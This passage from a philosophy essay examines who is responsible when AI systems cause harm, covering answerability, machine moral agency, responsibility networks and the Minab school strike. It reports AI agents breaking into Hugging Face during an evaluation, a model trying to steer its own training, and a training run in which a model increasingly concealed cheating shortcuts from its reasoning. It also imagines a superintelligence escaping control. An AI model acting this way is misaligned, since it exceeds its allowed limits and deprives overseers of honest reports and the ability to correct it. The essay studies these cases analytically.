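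Kiener then applies this to the driver, who took every reasonable precaution but failed to prevent the death. He argues that the driver's next best thing is to answer to the parents. If the driver instead called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents and hurt them a second time. Answering to them acknowledges that he and they are no longer strangers, and it gives them a claim on him because he caused the harm.

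The argument is weakest where it moves from the parent at the beach to the lorry driver. The parent did not do what there was reason to do, but the driver did everything his duty required, so it is unclear what he left undone. Kiener answers that the driver's precautions still failed in their aim. A critic could agree that the driver must speak to the parents but call this a new duty of decency towards grieving people. Kiener says it does not matter for his purposes whether the duty is old or new, but it would matter if the new duty were only one of decency, since a passer-by who saw the crash might have that duty too. Still, the driver clearly owes the parents something that a passer-by does not. Kiener's view does explain this difference, and he presents it as the best explanation of such cases, not as a knockdown argument.

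Answerability differs from blame because it does not depend on fault. If the driver's answer shows that he did nothing wrong, he has still answered, and nobody should blame him. If it shows that he was looking at his phone, blame may well follow. Strict answerability also differs from strict liability, a legal duty to pay or be punished that does not depend on proof of fault. Proof that the driver took care would not release him from strict liability, but for Kiener such proof is often the most important part of the driver's answer, and it can protect him from blame.

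### Many people to answer for one crash

Now suppose the lorry drives itself. Software engineers wrote the code that steers it, testers simulated unusual conditions, and compliance officers checked it against safety standards. Designers decided which warnings the user would see, consultants estimated the chance that several systems would fail together, and executives decided how much weight to give safety. Kiener gives each of them a duty suited to their role and a general duty to guard against the usual risks of driverless vehicles. The user must keep within the prescribed limits and stay alert enough to take over.

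It is harder to establish whether each of them *caused* the crash. Kiener explains this with two characters, Carol, an engineer, and Dan, who uses the vehicle. In one version, a fault in Carol's system and Dan's settings would each have been enough to make the vehicle speed up and crash. Kiener holds both of them fully answerable. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it.

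In another version, Dan's settings cause the crash before a fault in Carol's backup system can cause it. Only Dan has to answer for the crash, though Carol might have to answer for building a faulty backup. If an AI developer says that a rival would have built the same system anyway, Kiener's account implies that this does not excuse the developer. The rival, which did not build the system, is not answerable for the harm.

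Kiener thinks most AI accidents involve joint causation, in which several contributions are each necessary but none is enough alone. For example, a car skids and crashes because Carol's software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and because Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that responsibility should be proportionate to each person's causal contribution, but how to measure that contribution depends on one's theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy, Carol and Dan each did less than someone who could have caused the crash alone. If it means making a difference, they each did more, because either of them could have prevented the crash by acting otherwise.

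Answerability avoids most of this problem because a person either has to answer or does not. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, or may be called on to answer earlier, but someone who contributed little still has to answer. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits his condition well. OpenAI launched the agents and had a duty to keep them inside the test, so it has to answer for the break-in even if no one there understood the warnings. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue would also have to answer for their part.

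Abundance creates a dilemma, because there may be too many people to hold them all answerable in practice, but choosing only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that some of them could volunteer. He and the philosopher David Enoch had earlier argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, and critics replied that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. With strict answerability, Kiener has a better reply, because the volunteer was already answerable and is only giving others permission to start with them. Trystan Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, goes further and argues that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm.

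Volunteering could easily go wrong. A company might encourage a junior employee to step forward, or hire someone whose job is to apologise. Volunteers may also be less necessary than Kiener thinks. Nearly 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. As Lauwaert and Oimann recount, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship's design was poor. Working out who was responsible for what was difficult, but it was neither impossible nor arbitrary, because an inquiry can question dozens of people, starting with those who had the strongest duties. This would be much harder for an AGI that thousands of people had helped to build and millions had used.

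### Whether the view survives superintelligence

Suppose a company trains a system called Alder. Alder designs Birch with almost no human help, Birch designs Cedar, and eight months later Cedar shuts down a country's power grid. Did the people who trained Alder cause the blackout?

On Kiener's account they did, because even a small contribution counts, and without Alder there would have been no Cedar. Lauwaert and Oimann note that some AI systems already design others, but they deny that any such system comes into being without human involvement. The problem is that so many people contributed, including the engineers who made Alder's chips and perhaps everyone whose writing the company used as training data. Someone who posted recipes online in 2014 had no duty to guard against blackouts, so Kiener's condition excludes them. As the chain gets longer, who has to answer depends increasingly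 on the duty to guard rather than on causation.

People who let an AI system design its own successor without supervision very plausibly have a duty to guard against what the successor might do. If so, Alder's developers would be answerable for Cedar's choice to cut the power even if Cedar were an agent in its own right. A critic might object that Cedar's choice breaks the link to the developers, just as parents do not usually answer for crimes their grandchildren commit. But parents, unlike the developers, have no general duty to guard against what their adult descendants do.

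The duty to guard faces a harder objection. Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", which Danaher explains as the principle that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. If no one can restrain a superintelligence, no one can have a duty to restrain it, and Kiener's condition would apply to nobody in the cases where the harm was greatest.

One reply is that people can have a duty to guard against a harm even if they cannot guarantee that it won't happen. A lorry driver has a duty to watch for children, even though he cannot be certain that none will run into the road. Kiener's duty also exists before the harm, when developers can still test the system, limit it or decide not to build it. Making themselves powerless later does not remove that duty, just as cutting the brake cables would not remove the driver's.

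This works for the developers but not for everyone. A technician who joined the company a year after its superintelligence had escaped control might be unable to do anything about it, and would have no duty to try. Over time, only the people who made the early choices would be answerable, and eventually they would die. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a related objection to the instrumental view, that an autonomous system may have no human operator and a search for a responsible owner may fail. For example, an agent might keep paying for its own servers long after its owner's death. The owner may have been reckless to start it, but blaming the owner does not help someone the agent defrauded last week.

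Kiener argues that a responsibility gap exists only if responsibility is both absent and needed. Victims may want more than an answer, even when someone can give one, but he doubts that people would also need blame once they had a fair and workable way of holding one another answerable. Answering already expresses respect for victims, and he expects it to encourage trust and care. People can still be blamed if an inquiry finds them at fault. He challenges those who believe in the gap to explain what else is missing.

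Lauwaert and Oimann offer him some support, pointing out that engineers can often prevent a repeat of an accident by repairing the system, and that a funeral can affirm a dead soldier's worth without anyone being punished. They seem right about prevention, but repairs and ceremonies may not satisfy the family. The lorry driver's answer is worth having partly because he was there and finds it painful to give. A letter from one of forty engineers, who once adjusted a sensor, would mean much less.

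The answer may also disappoint the family. Kiener distinguishes answering for one's conduct from explaining how a machine works, so an engineer can answer even when the system is too opaque for them to know why the lorry swerved. But the family would learn only why people built and released the lorry, and might never learn why it hit their child.

An answer does not pay for a wheelchair either, so victims who need money would still have to rely on insurance or the law.

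Victims also need somewhere to ask for an explanation. Johnson describes accountability as requiring a forum that can demand one. If a superintelligence took over, the people who built it might still owe everyone an explanation, but there might be no court or parliament with the power to make them give it.

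## The view that advanced machines could be responsible themselves

After a fatal crash, the victim's family might value an answer from the self-driving lorry itself, provided that it could give a real one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps on whether AI could be a moral agent. The accommodating camp holds that a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle have the capacities moral agency needs. The sceptical camp holds that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. According to *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019), most philosophers at the time thought that existing robots did not qualify. The dispute is mainly about what engineers could build in the future.

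### What the main theories require

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to schedule repairs. In January an elderly tenant's boiler fails, and the agent makes her wait nine days because a cheaper engineer is free the following week. She is hospitalised with pneumonia. What would have to be true of the agent for it to be responsible?

On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential theory, a machine would have to be able to respond to reasons to be responsible. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides this capacity into parts. Suppose a machine delays sending someone to help a tenant in cold weather. It must be able to notice that the tenant's age and the weather matter morally, count them as reasons against the delay, and change its decision because of them. If it would have sent someone the same day had it learned that she was ill, it has at least some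 of this capacity. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a weak version is enough and does not require superior intelligence. That seems right, because people who often miss good reasons are still responsible for what they do.

Other theories base responsibility on the quality of an agent's will. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whom Véliz (2021) quotes in *Moral zombies*, understands good will as responsiveness to moral reasons and ill will as responsiveness to sinister ones. She treats indifference as another failing. An agent that knew the tenant might freeze and gave this no weight would show indifference. If nobody had told it her age or the temperature, the delay would reveal much less about its will, assuming it had one.

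Some philosophers instead tie responsibility to emotions. The tenant might resent the agent, but resentment seems to presuppose that its target can feel guilt. Semler, who thinks a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent, admits that these philosophers will not be convinced.

Finally, an answerable agent must be able to account for its actions. It would need to tell the tenant why she waited, listen when she said the saving was not worth it, and treat her objection as a reason to act differently. Its account would also have to be true, so repeating the same moving apology after every complaint would not be enough.

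### List's argument from companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List bases his case for machine responsibility on companies. He defines an intentional agent as something that has representations of how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. Companies seem to fit this definition. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as an agent that pursues profit, and List thinks they could not explain it nearly as well otherwise. He argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, which is also why we believe in gravity. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, because treating them as one does not help explain what they do.

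Being an agent is not enough for responsibility, since a fox is an agent too. List proposes three conditions, which he treats as jointly sufficient:

1. The agent can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
2. It has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to that information.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

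A well-organised company can meet the conditions for responsibility. Its ethics committee and compliance department can judge, on behalf of the whole company, what is permissible, and its procedures can make staff act on that judgement. The company is also what Philip Pettit calls "conversable", because outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons back, which they cannot do with a fox.

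List follows Pettit in using the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster to show what happens when the law considers only individuals and not the company. The inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the responsibility that courts assigned to individuals fell well short of what the deaths seemed to call for. List considers the company a candidate for responsibility because it could meet the three conditions. The shortfall alone would not be enough, since a hurricane can also do enormous damage for which no person is to blame, and nobody should blame the hurricane.

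These conditions do not require an agent to be biological or human. List thinks agency can run on biological, social or electronic "hardware", and describes companies as AI systems whose hardware is social. If a company can be responsible, he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not be. He adds that early AI systems did not come close to meeting the conditions.

In List's view, people are responsible for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. Like Sparrow, he compares the builders to parents, who shape their children but do not normally answer for them as adults. The comparison offers a reply to critics who might say that any responsibility must belong to the people who build and run these systems. In the boiler case, the manager who set the savings target and the developer who never tested the agent on vulnerable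 tenants could both be at fault, and the agent could be responsible as well if it met the conditions.

A weakness in the comparison between AI systems and companies, which List discusses in his footnotes, is that a company may respond to moral reasons only because the people in it do. A company's ethics committee contains people who would feel ashamed to approve something cruel, but an AI system has no members to feel that shame. List replies that how a company comes to be conversable does not matter, as long as it is.

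List's opponents deny this. Suppose a company replaced its ethics committee, managers and staff with software, one person at a time, until nobody was left. If its decisions and explanations stayed as good as before, List's conditions imply that it would be as responsible as ever. Someone who thinks that responsibility requires feeling would say that the company stopped being responsible at some point during the replacement. The existence of responsible companies shows that a responsible agent need not be an individual human, but it does not settle whether an agent with no conscious parts could be responsible.

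List also considers how engineers could build moral agency. They could write moral rules into the system, which makes its behaviour easier to verify in advance but requires someone to state morality as a set of rules. Or they could train the system on many examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but makes the result harder to check. Developers of current language models rely heavily on training, so they have this problem.

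He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to be responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility. Insurance or other assets would cover fines and compensation. For now, regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the requirement for a representative.

### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a much lower bar in 2004 with what they called "mind-less morality". As Véliz explains their view, an agent is morally accountable for good or evil if it is the source of it, but morally responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. The repairs agent could therefore be accountable for the tenant's illness without having a mind.

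This could be useful to an engineer who needs to find a harmful program and switch it off without first settling whether it has beliefs, but it offers the tenant very little. Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already makes it a proper target of praise or blame, and that acting independently of people does not prove moral agency, since tornadoes do that too. Floridi and Sanders's definition of "accountable" is much closer to causal responsibility than to answerability.

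In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen were mainly interested in how to build machines that behave well. They thought the important question for that purpose was whether a machine is functionally equivalent to a moral agent, meaning that it responds to morally relevant facts as a moral agent would. The repairs agent would have to do much more to meet this standard than to count as the source of a harm. It would have to act well when a tenant understated her illness or a landlord lied about having fixed the heating.

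Véliz doubts that machines will ever respond to moral reasons, because programmers can give them only proxies for those reasons. For example, a program instructed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Current language models don't make this mistake, but the worry about proxies still applies in a different form, because training rewards whatever the grader measures, which may itself be only a proxy.

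Daniel Tigard takes a position between these extremes. He denies that machines create a responsibility gap, but he has also developed an idea of "artificial moral responsibility", on which people might reasonably hold machines responsible in some ways and not in others. If responsibility comes in several kinds, a system could be able to answer for a decision without being a fitting target for anger. This distinction would suit many of the cases in which the accommodating and sceptical camps are arguing about different things. However, a tenant might place little value on an answer from a system that could not be sorry.

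In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) counts behaviour as action if we can explain it both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation. A household robot, however, might leave the dishes unwashed and explain that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. If its owner can routinely deal with it in this way, the owner can reasonably regard it as an agent, even while knowing exactly how its program works.

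A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and draws one. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that such a draw is not a choice, and that the model does not own its outputs as commitments. Keshet is right that randomness doesn't turn an output into a choice. However, a complete description of the mechanism would not rule out explaining the output in terms of reasons, any more than a complete description of a brain would rule out explaining a person's actions that way. Whether a model keeps its commitments is a separate question that people can test.

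Hooker then argues that reasons must be consistent for everyone who has them. A policy of lying merely for convenience would defeat itself if everyone followed it, because nobody would believe the lies. Hooker therefore considers the liar's reasoning incoherent, and holds that incoherent reasoning cannot explain an action. Hooker concludes that unethical behaviour is not action at all, and that a truly autonomous machine would never behave unethically.

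This avoids the problem by definition. If a swindler's careful fraud is not an action, the swindler has no wrong action to be responsible for, and the same is true of every wrongdoer, human or machine. Hooker accepts something close to this and proposes replacing responsibility with incentives for good conduct. The argument seemed to support responsible machines, but it leaves no responsible agents of any kind. Hooker's account of agency is still useful without the claim that all action is ethical.

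### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a person does but has no conscious experience. Véliz imagines *moral* zombies, who give to charity, keep promises and occasionally betray their friends, but never feel pleasure, pain, guilt or sympathy. She thinks that algorithms are already partial versions of these zombies and that neither could be a moral agent.

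Véliz argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Suppose a moral zombie is standing on someone's foot and steps off when the person says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to that reason, because it has no idea what hurting is like. Similarly, the repairs agent could rank "tenant is cold" above "engineer is expensive", but for Véliz this would only be an ordering of items on a list.

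Véliz also claimed in 2021 that an algorithm cannot question the purpose for which people made it, and that a killer robot could not become a pacifist after thinking about the consequences. This no longer reliably describes how AI systems behave, since one of the agents in the Hugging Face incident called the activity malicious and did not take part. A sceptic can reply that the agent was only imitating a moral objection, but then the dispute is entirely about what underlies the behaviour.

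Semler answers Véliz by arguing that none of the capacities required for moral agency needs consciousness. Much of what we believe and want has no particular feel. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard may feel nothing about it, but the desire still explains why they go to the cupboard. A being that had never been in pain could know that pain is bad, that people try to avoid it and what tends to cause it, which is enough to work out what it ought to do.

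Semler's examples about understanding are more open to challenge. A person who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally, and we can see that it is wrong to torment an octopus without knowing what the torment is like for it. But Véliz had already allowed for this, since she thinks we don't need to have felt every kind of pain, only enough to know what pleasure and pain are like. Everyone in Semler's examples has felt something. Semler acknowledges this limitation, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, and asks Véliz's side to explain why a small amount of feeling should make so much difference.

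Feeling may be necessary for responsibility because it gives moral facts their importance. Someone with no experience might learn that pain is bad in the way a student learns that a verb is irregular. Semler replies that a machine could desire other people's wellbeing without feeling anything, and might even have fewer selfish desires than we do. This is plausible if a desire is whatever plays the right part in producing action, but not if desiring something requires caring about it, so the argument about machines depends on an older disagreement about desire. Semler has at least shown that Véliz cannot treat the need for feeling as obvious.

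### The designed-history objection

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot could have every capacity required for moral agency and still not be responsible, because of how it came to have them. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. In Mele's best-known example, brainwashers give a philosopher called Beth the values of Ann, a far more industrious colleague, overnight. Beth now thinks like Ann, but she did not develop her devotion to work over many years as Ann did. It seems unfair to treat Beth's new values as fully her own. Hakli and Mäkelä think that being engineered undermines robots' autonomy too. They also reject the idea that people and machines could together form a responsible "hybrid" agent.

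Hooker replies that nature and society implant our reasons too, and we don't usually think this takes away our autonomy. List makes a similar point with a comparison to parents. Both replies are a little hasty, because parents have nothing like an engineer's power over what a child will want.

But Beth is not a good model for a robot either, because the brainwashers wronged her by overriding values that she already had, and a new machine has none. It is more like an infant, who also starts with dispositions that it did not choose. We hold adults responsible because they have had years to examine the values they were raised with and reject some of them. This is a reasonable reply to Hakli and Mäkelä for a machine that could do the same, but not for one that could only act on its initial values, however cleverly.

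The word "designed" also suggests more deliberate choice than AI developers exercise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common as a model goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful behaviour. Developers would have little need for such a framework if they picked each trait. Still, a trait that nobody intended is not automatically the model's own, just as a bad temper caused by a head injury is not the patient's doing.

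There are early signs that models try to influence their own training. OpenAI describes an internal model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. It avoided some behaviour that training might reinforce, much as a person might avoid a first cigarette for fear of becoming a smoker. In some cases it also asked for its outputs to be left out of training or for an attempt to receive a negative reward.

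This habit presumably came from training too, so it does not prove autonomy. The more a system can shape its own values, the weaker the designed-history objection becomes, but the harder it is for its developers to keep those values safe. Careful developers therefore have good reason to prevent the independence that would make the system more responsible.

### Punishing a machine

Sparrow argues that only those who can be punished can be responsible, and that punishment must involve suffering. Véliz adds that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only a being that values freedom.

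One reply separates responsibility from punishment. A woman who confesses to a crime on her deathbed is responsible for it even if she dies before anyone can punish her. Semler makes a similar point about praise. An unfeeling agent could deserve praise even though it would be out of place to praise it in order to make it happy. The deathbed case shows that we can't always carry out a deserved punishment, but it does not quite refute Sparrow, whose claim is about beings that nobody could *ever* punish. A better response is to ask why answerability should require punishment at all. If the repairs agent could truthfully explain its decision and change its conduct in response to the tenant's objection, it would be doing much of what we ask of an answerable person.

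Another response compares AI systems with companies, which courts fine even though they do not suffer. List suggests requiring AI systems to have assets or insurance so that they could pay fines too. But fines influence companies largely because shareholders lose money and managers lose bonuses. An AI system would have a comparable stake only if it needed the money for something it was trying to achieve. A fine might then deter it without being punishment in Sparrow's sense.

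Punishing an AI is more complicated when it has many copies. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model. Deleting one copy would leave the model unchanged. Retraining the model might prevent another attack, but it would also alter copies that had refused to take part, and it seems more like repairing a fault than punishing an offender. Hooker would accept that, because he thinks the point of holding anyone responsible is to encourage better behaviour.

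Developers could perhaps answer Sparrow's objection that machines cannot be punished by building machines that can suffer. That would be a very bad reason to create suffering, and punishing the machine would create another victim without helping the first victim's family.

### Where greater intelligence would help

A more intelligent system would more easily meet List's knowledge condition. It might notice that a tenant's last three phone calls had become shorter and more confused, and work out that she was ill before anyone told it. It could also weigh more considerations at once and explain its decision in words that suited the listener. If responsibility requires only responsiveness to reasons, AGI could come very close to being responsible.

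Intelligence seems to contribute less to motivation. Véliz appeals to the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If this is correct, a superintelligence might understand the tenant's situation better than her daughter does and still be indifferent to it. Véliz adds that a chess program that found chess frivolous could at least switch itself off in protest, so its limited intelligence cannot be what prevents it from being a moral agent. This example is unconvincing because the program would need to know a good deal about the world before it could find anything frivolous.

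Véliz's better evidence is psychopathy. Some psychopaths are highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, yet feel no guilt. Véliz takes this to show that they do not appreciate moral reasons and are not full moral agents. Semler points out that they might understand morality but be bad moral agents, or that poor self-control might explain their behaviour better than a lack of feeling. The evidence does not show which explanation is correct, but none of them supports the hope that intelligence brings moral concern.

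Greater intelligence could help answer the designed-history objection if it enabled a system to examine its own values and revise them for good reasons. But it would not give an unfeeling machine feelings or anything to fear from punishment. A superintelligence could therefore be responsible under one respectable theory and not at all responsible under another.

### Whether current models can answer for what they do

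An agent that answers for its conduct has to give its real reasons. A mishap at Google shows how easily training can make a model's written reasoning an unreliable account of those reasons.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), discusses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating mistakenly also affected the model's written reasoning. During the run, features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, while words about cheating became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the amount of cheating, the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. In a comparable run without this pressure on the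 reasoning, the frequency of words about cheating stayed roughly constant.

The model's output still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, and one small run doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. An unmentioned shortcut also doesn't prove that a system is unfit to be responsible, since people often hide what they have done and we blame them more for it. But a person who conceals a theft knows about it and has decided not to mention it. The results are consistent with the model having something like an intention to hide its shortcuts, but also with the penalty simply having made certain words less likely.

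Even without such a penalty, a model's explanation of itself may be wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the internal processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models denied seeing any hint in a question although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tests models' reports about their own states, such as uncertainty. The reports changed when the situation was framed differently, even though the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same.

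*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. It tested whether other models could better predict a model's behavior when given its explanation. The explanations raised accuracy for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong. So the explanations contain real information about how models decide, although most of the wrong predictions remained wrong.

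The same experiments give little reason to expect that more capable models will automatically explain themselves better. Explanations improved with size in one family of open models and tended to improve in another, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. More reasoning helped only a little. Developers may also choose to show less of the reasoning. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) discusses a report that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking.

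People are also poor judges of their own motives, and Hooker observes that we regard one another as agents even though we are exasperatingly hard to read. Demanding perfect self-knowledge from a machine would be unreasonable. But we know a great deal about how people deceive themselves and have a lifetime of practice spotting it. We have had only a few years with language models, and their failures are often unlike ours.

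Models have trouble with moral consistency too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of their own, and counts this as evidence against robust moral competence. *Against Coercion*, however, argues that current models already respond to some reasons, because otherwise they could not deal with demanding users. Both assessments can be correct, since a model may respond sensibly to one set of reasons at one time and to a different set later.

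### What a future system would have to show

The repairs agent's decisions would first have to depend on the right facts. Testers could give it hundreds of versions of the boiler case, changing the tenant's health, the weather and the cost of the engineer. Its decisions should change with her health, but not when the testers merely reworded her message or when the agent had reason to believe that nobody was checking. Most importantly, it should sometimes give up a saving it had been instructed to pursue, and tell the housing association that it had done so. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it should not be enough for an agent to recognise a reason in writing.

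Investigators would have to test the agent's explanations separately. If it said it delayed the repair because the tenant had a spare heater, then removing the heater should change the decision. They would also need evidence independent of the agent's account. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box" for this purpose, which would continuously record what a system sensed and what was happening inside it. List compares it to an aircraft's flight recorder. For a language model, however, a recording of billions of numbers would be of little use until researchers could interpret it.

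The agent would also need to stand by what it said. If it promised the tenant on Monday that it would never again leave someone over 80 without heating, the copy that handled repairs on Friday should keep the promise. This would answer part of Keshet's complaint that models do not own their outputs as commitments. The agent should be willing to revise the rule if given a good argument that it was too rigid, but not abandon it just because a contractor asked three times.

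If a system did all this over several years, there would be a good case for holding it answerable under theories that require only responsiveness to reasons. It would not meet Véliz's standard, because a moral zombie could pass every one of these tests. She requires the system to feel something, and there is no agreed way to find out whether a machine does.

People will probably have to decide how to treat such systems before that dispute is settled, and the possible mistakes are not equally serious. If we wrongly refuse to treat the repairs agent as responsible, the tenant loses an apology that might have meant something. If we wrongly treat it as responsible, Véliz warns, the people who built and deployed it could escape blame and would have less reason to be careful with the next one.

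## The view that responsibility belongs to networks of people and machines

The repairs agent, its manager and its developer all contributed to the tenant's long wait for her boiler. Some philosophers think it makes more sense to start with the whole group than to examine these parties one at a time, looking for someone who meets the conditions of responsibility.

When no single member of a human-machine network produced the outcome, "AI responsibility" could mean that people must answer for the AI system's part, that the AI system must answer for its own part, or that the network must answer as a whole. Supporters of the network view differ on which of these they mean.

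They all respond to the problem of many hands, which has an easy form and a hard one. In the easy form, several people did wrong and an inquiry has to work out who did what, as after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) regards this as a practical difficulty. In the hard form, many innocent actions combine to do harm, so a thorough inquiry clears everyone.

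### Loh's responsibility networks

In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh takes the idea of a responsibility network from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser. Each party in the network is responsible to the extent that it has the capacities responsibility requires. Loh has in mind enormous networks, such as the global financial market or road traffic. Nobody could be responsible for all of road traffic, but it can be divided into smaller matters, such as getting from A to B safely or preparing young drivers for the ethical side of driving, and one can identify the people responsible for each.

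The same party can hold several positions at once. A driving instructor answers to a licensing body for her teaching, acts as the authority when she judges her pupils, and is someone drivers owe care to when she crosses the road. In Loh's view, people can be responsible for a self-driving car, and perhaps even towards it, but the car itself bears no responsibility. Loh also doubts that the concept of responsibility would still serve its purpose if it did not require a bearer.

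The network view is mainly a way of sorting responsibilities that people already have. It keeps an inquiry from stopping at the first plausible culprit, but it doesn't guarantee that each party's share of the blame will add up to the full amount that seems warranted. In the case of the hospital scheduling system, an inquiry might find both the supplier and the manager at fault, and their combined blame might still be much less than the death seemed to warrant.

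### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The article relays a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named too much reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

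The AI system is Maven, made by Palantir. It analyses satellite images, drone and radar data, and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that, before the strike, no one acted on an analyst's warning about inaccurate data, according to a Russian translation in ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026).

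Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

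Loh's five-part analysis helps to separate the disagreements. The clearest part is *towards whom* someone is responsible: the dead children, the survivors and their families. The *norms* include ordinary morality and the rule of international law that attackers must take feasible steps to check that a target is military.

What people are responsible for is more contested. It could be the launch, the failure to update the data, the staffing cuts, or the decision to rely on software for work that used to take human analysts hours. "Too much reliance on AI" also describes something people did. Palantir's statement and the officials' account may both be true, since software can work exactly as designed on information that is years out of date.

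Different people are responsible for different things. Officers answer for approving the target, intelligence staff for the data, and senior officials for the cuts. Palantir would answer for any defects in Maven or for misleading its customer about what Maven could do. Anthropic's responsibility is harder to judge because nobody has publicly established whether Claude contributed to this strike. In Loh's scheme, Maven and Claude belong under "for what" rather than "who".

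The *authority* is the weakest part. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN) reports that investigators began work in March and interviewed service members, but that the military delayed a related intelligence review. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The institution under suspicion therefore controls much of the evidence, and the families have little power to make it explain its actions.

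US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, although the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike at the time of the report. This suggests that a network of people and machines can start correcting its procedures before anyone in it has answered for the harm.

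### Floridi's faultless responsibility

Correction is the main purpose of Floridi's theory, which he designed for the hard form of the many-hands problem. He points out that intentions do not combine as causes do. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob means to do another, and together the two actions cause a flood, it does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause a flood. A theory that starts from intentions will find nobody responsible. Floridi starts from the flood, and asks how to change the network that caused it. His procedure has five steps:

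1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Find the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold every agent in the network fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

Suppose a village pharmacy has no insulin for four days after a public holiday, and a diabetic customer ends up in intensive care. Five members of the supply network contributed.

| Member | Innocent action | Correction |
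|---|---|---|
| Priya, the pharmacy chain's buyer | Keeps stocks low so that less medicine expires | Sets a higher minimum for insulin |
| A forecasting system that learns from sales | Predicts a quiet week | Gives more weight to holidays |
| The wholesaler's AI ordering agent | Fills the largest orders first | Keeps a reserve for small pharmacies |
| Tom, who plans deliveries | Cuts the village route to two days a week | Adds an emergency run |
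| Elena, the pharmacist | Lets regular customers collect two months' supply | Checks the remaining stock first |

The first step identifies the four days without insulin, not anyone's mistake. The second traces the shortage to these five. The third assigns each of them full responsibility rather than a fifth of it. They then make their corrections. If the village runs out of insulin for half a day at the next holiday, they repeat the procedure.

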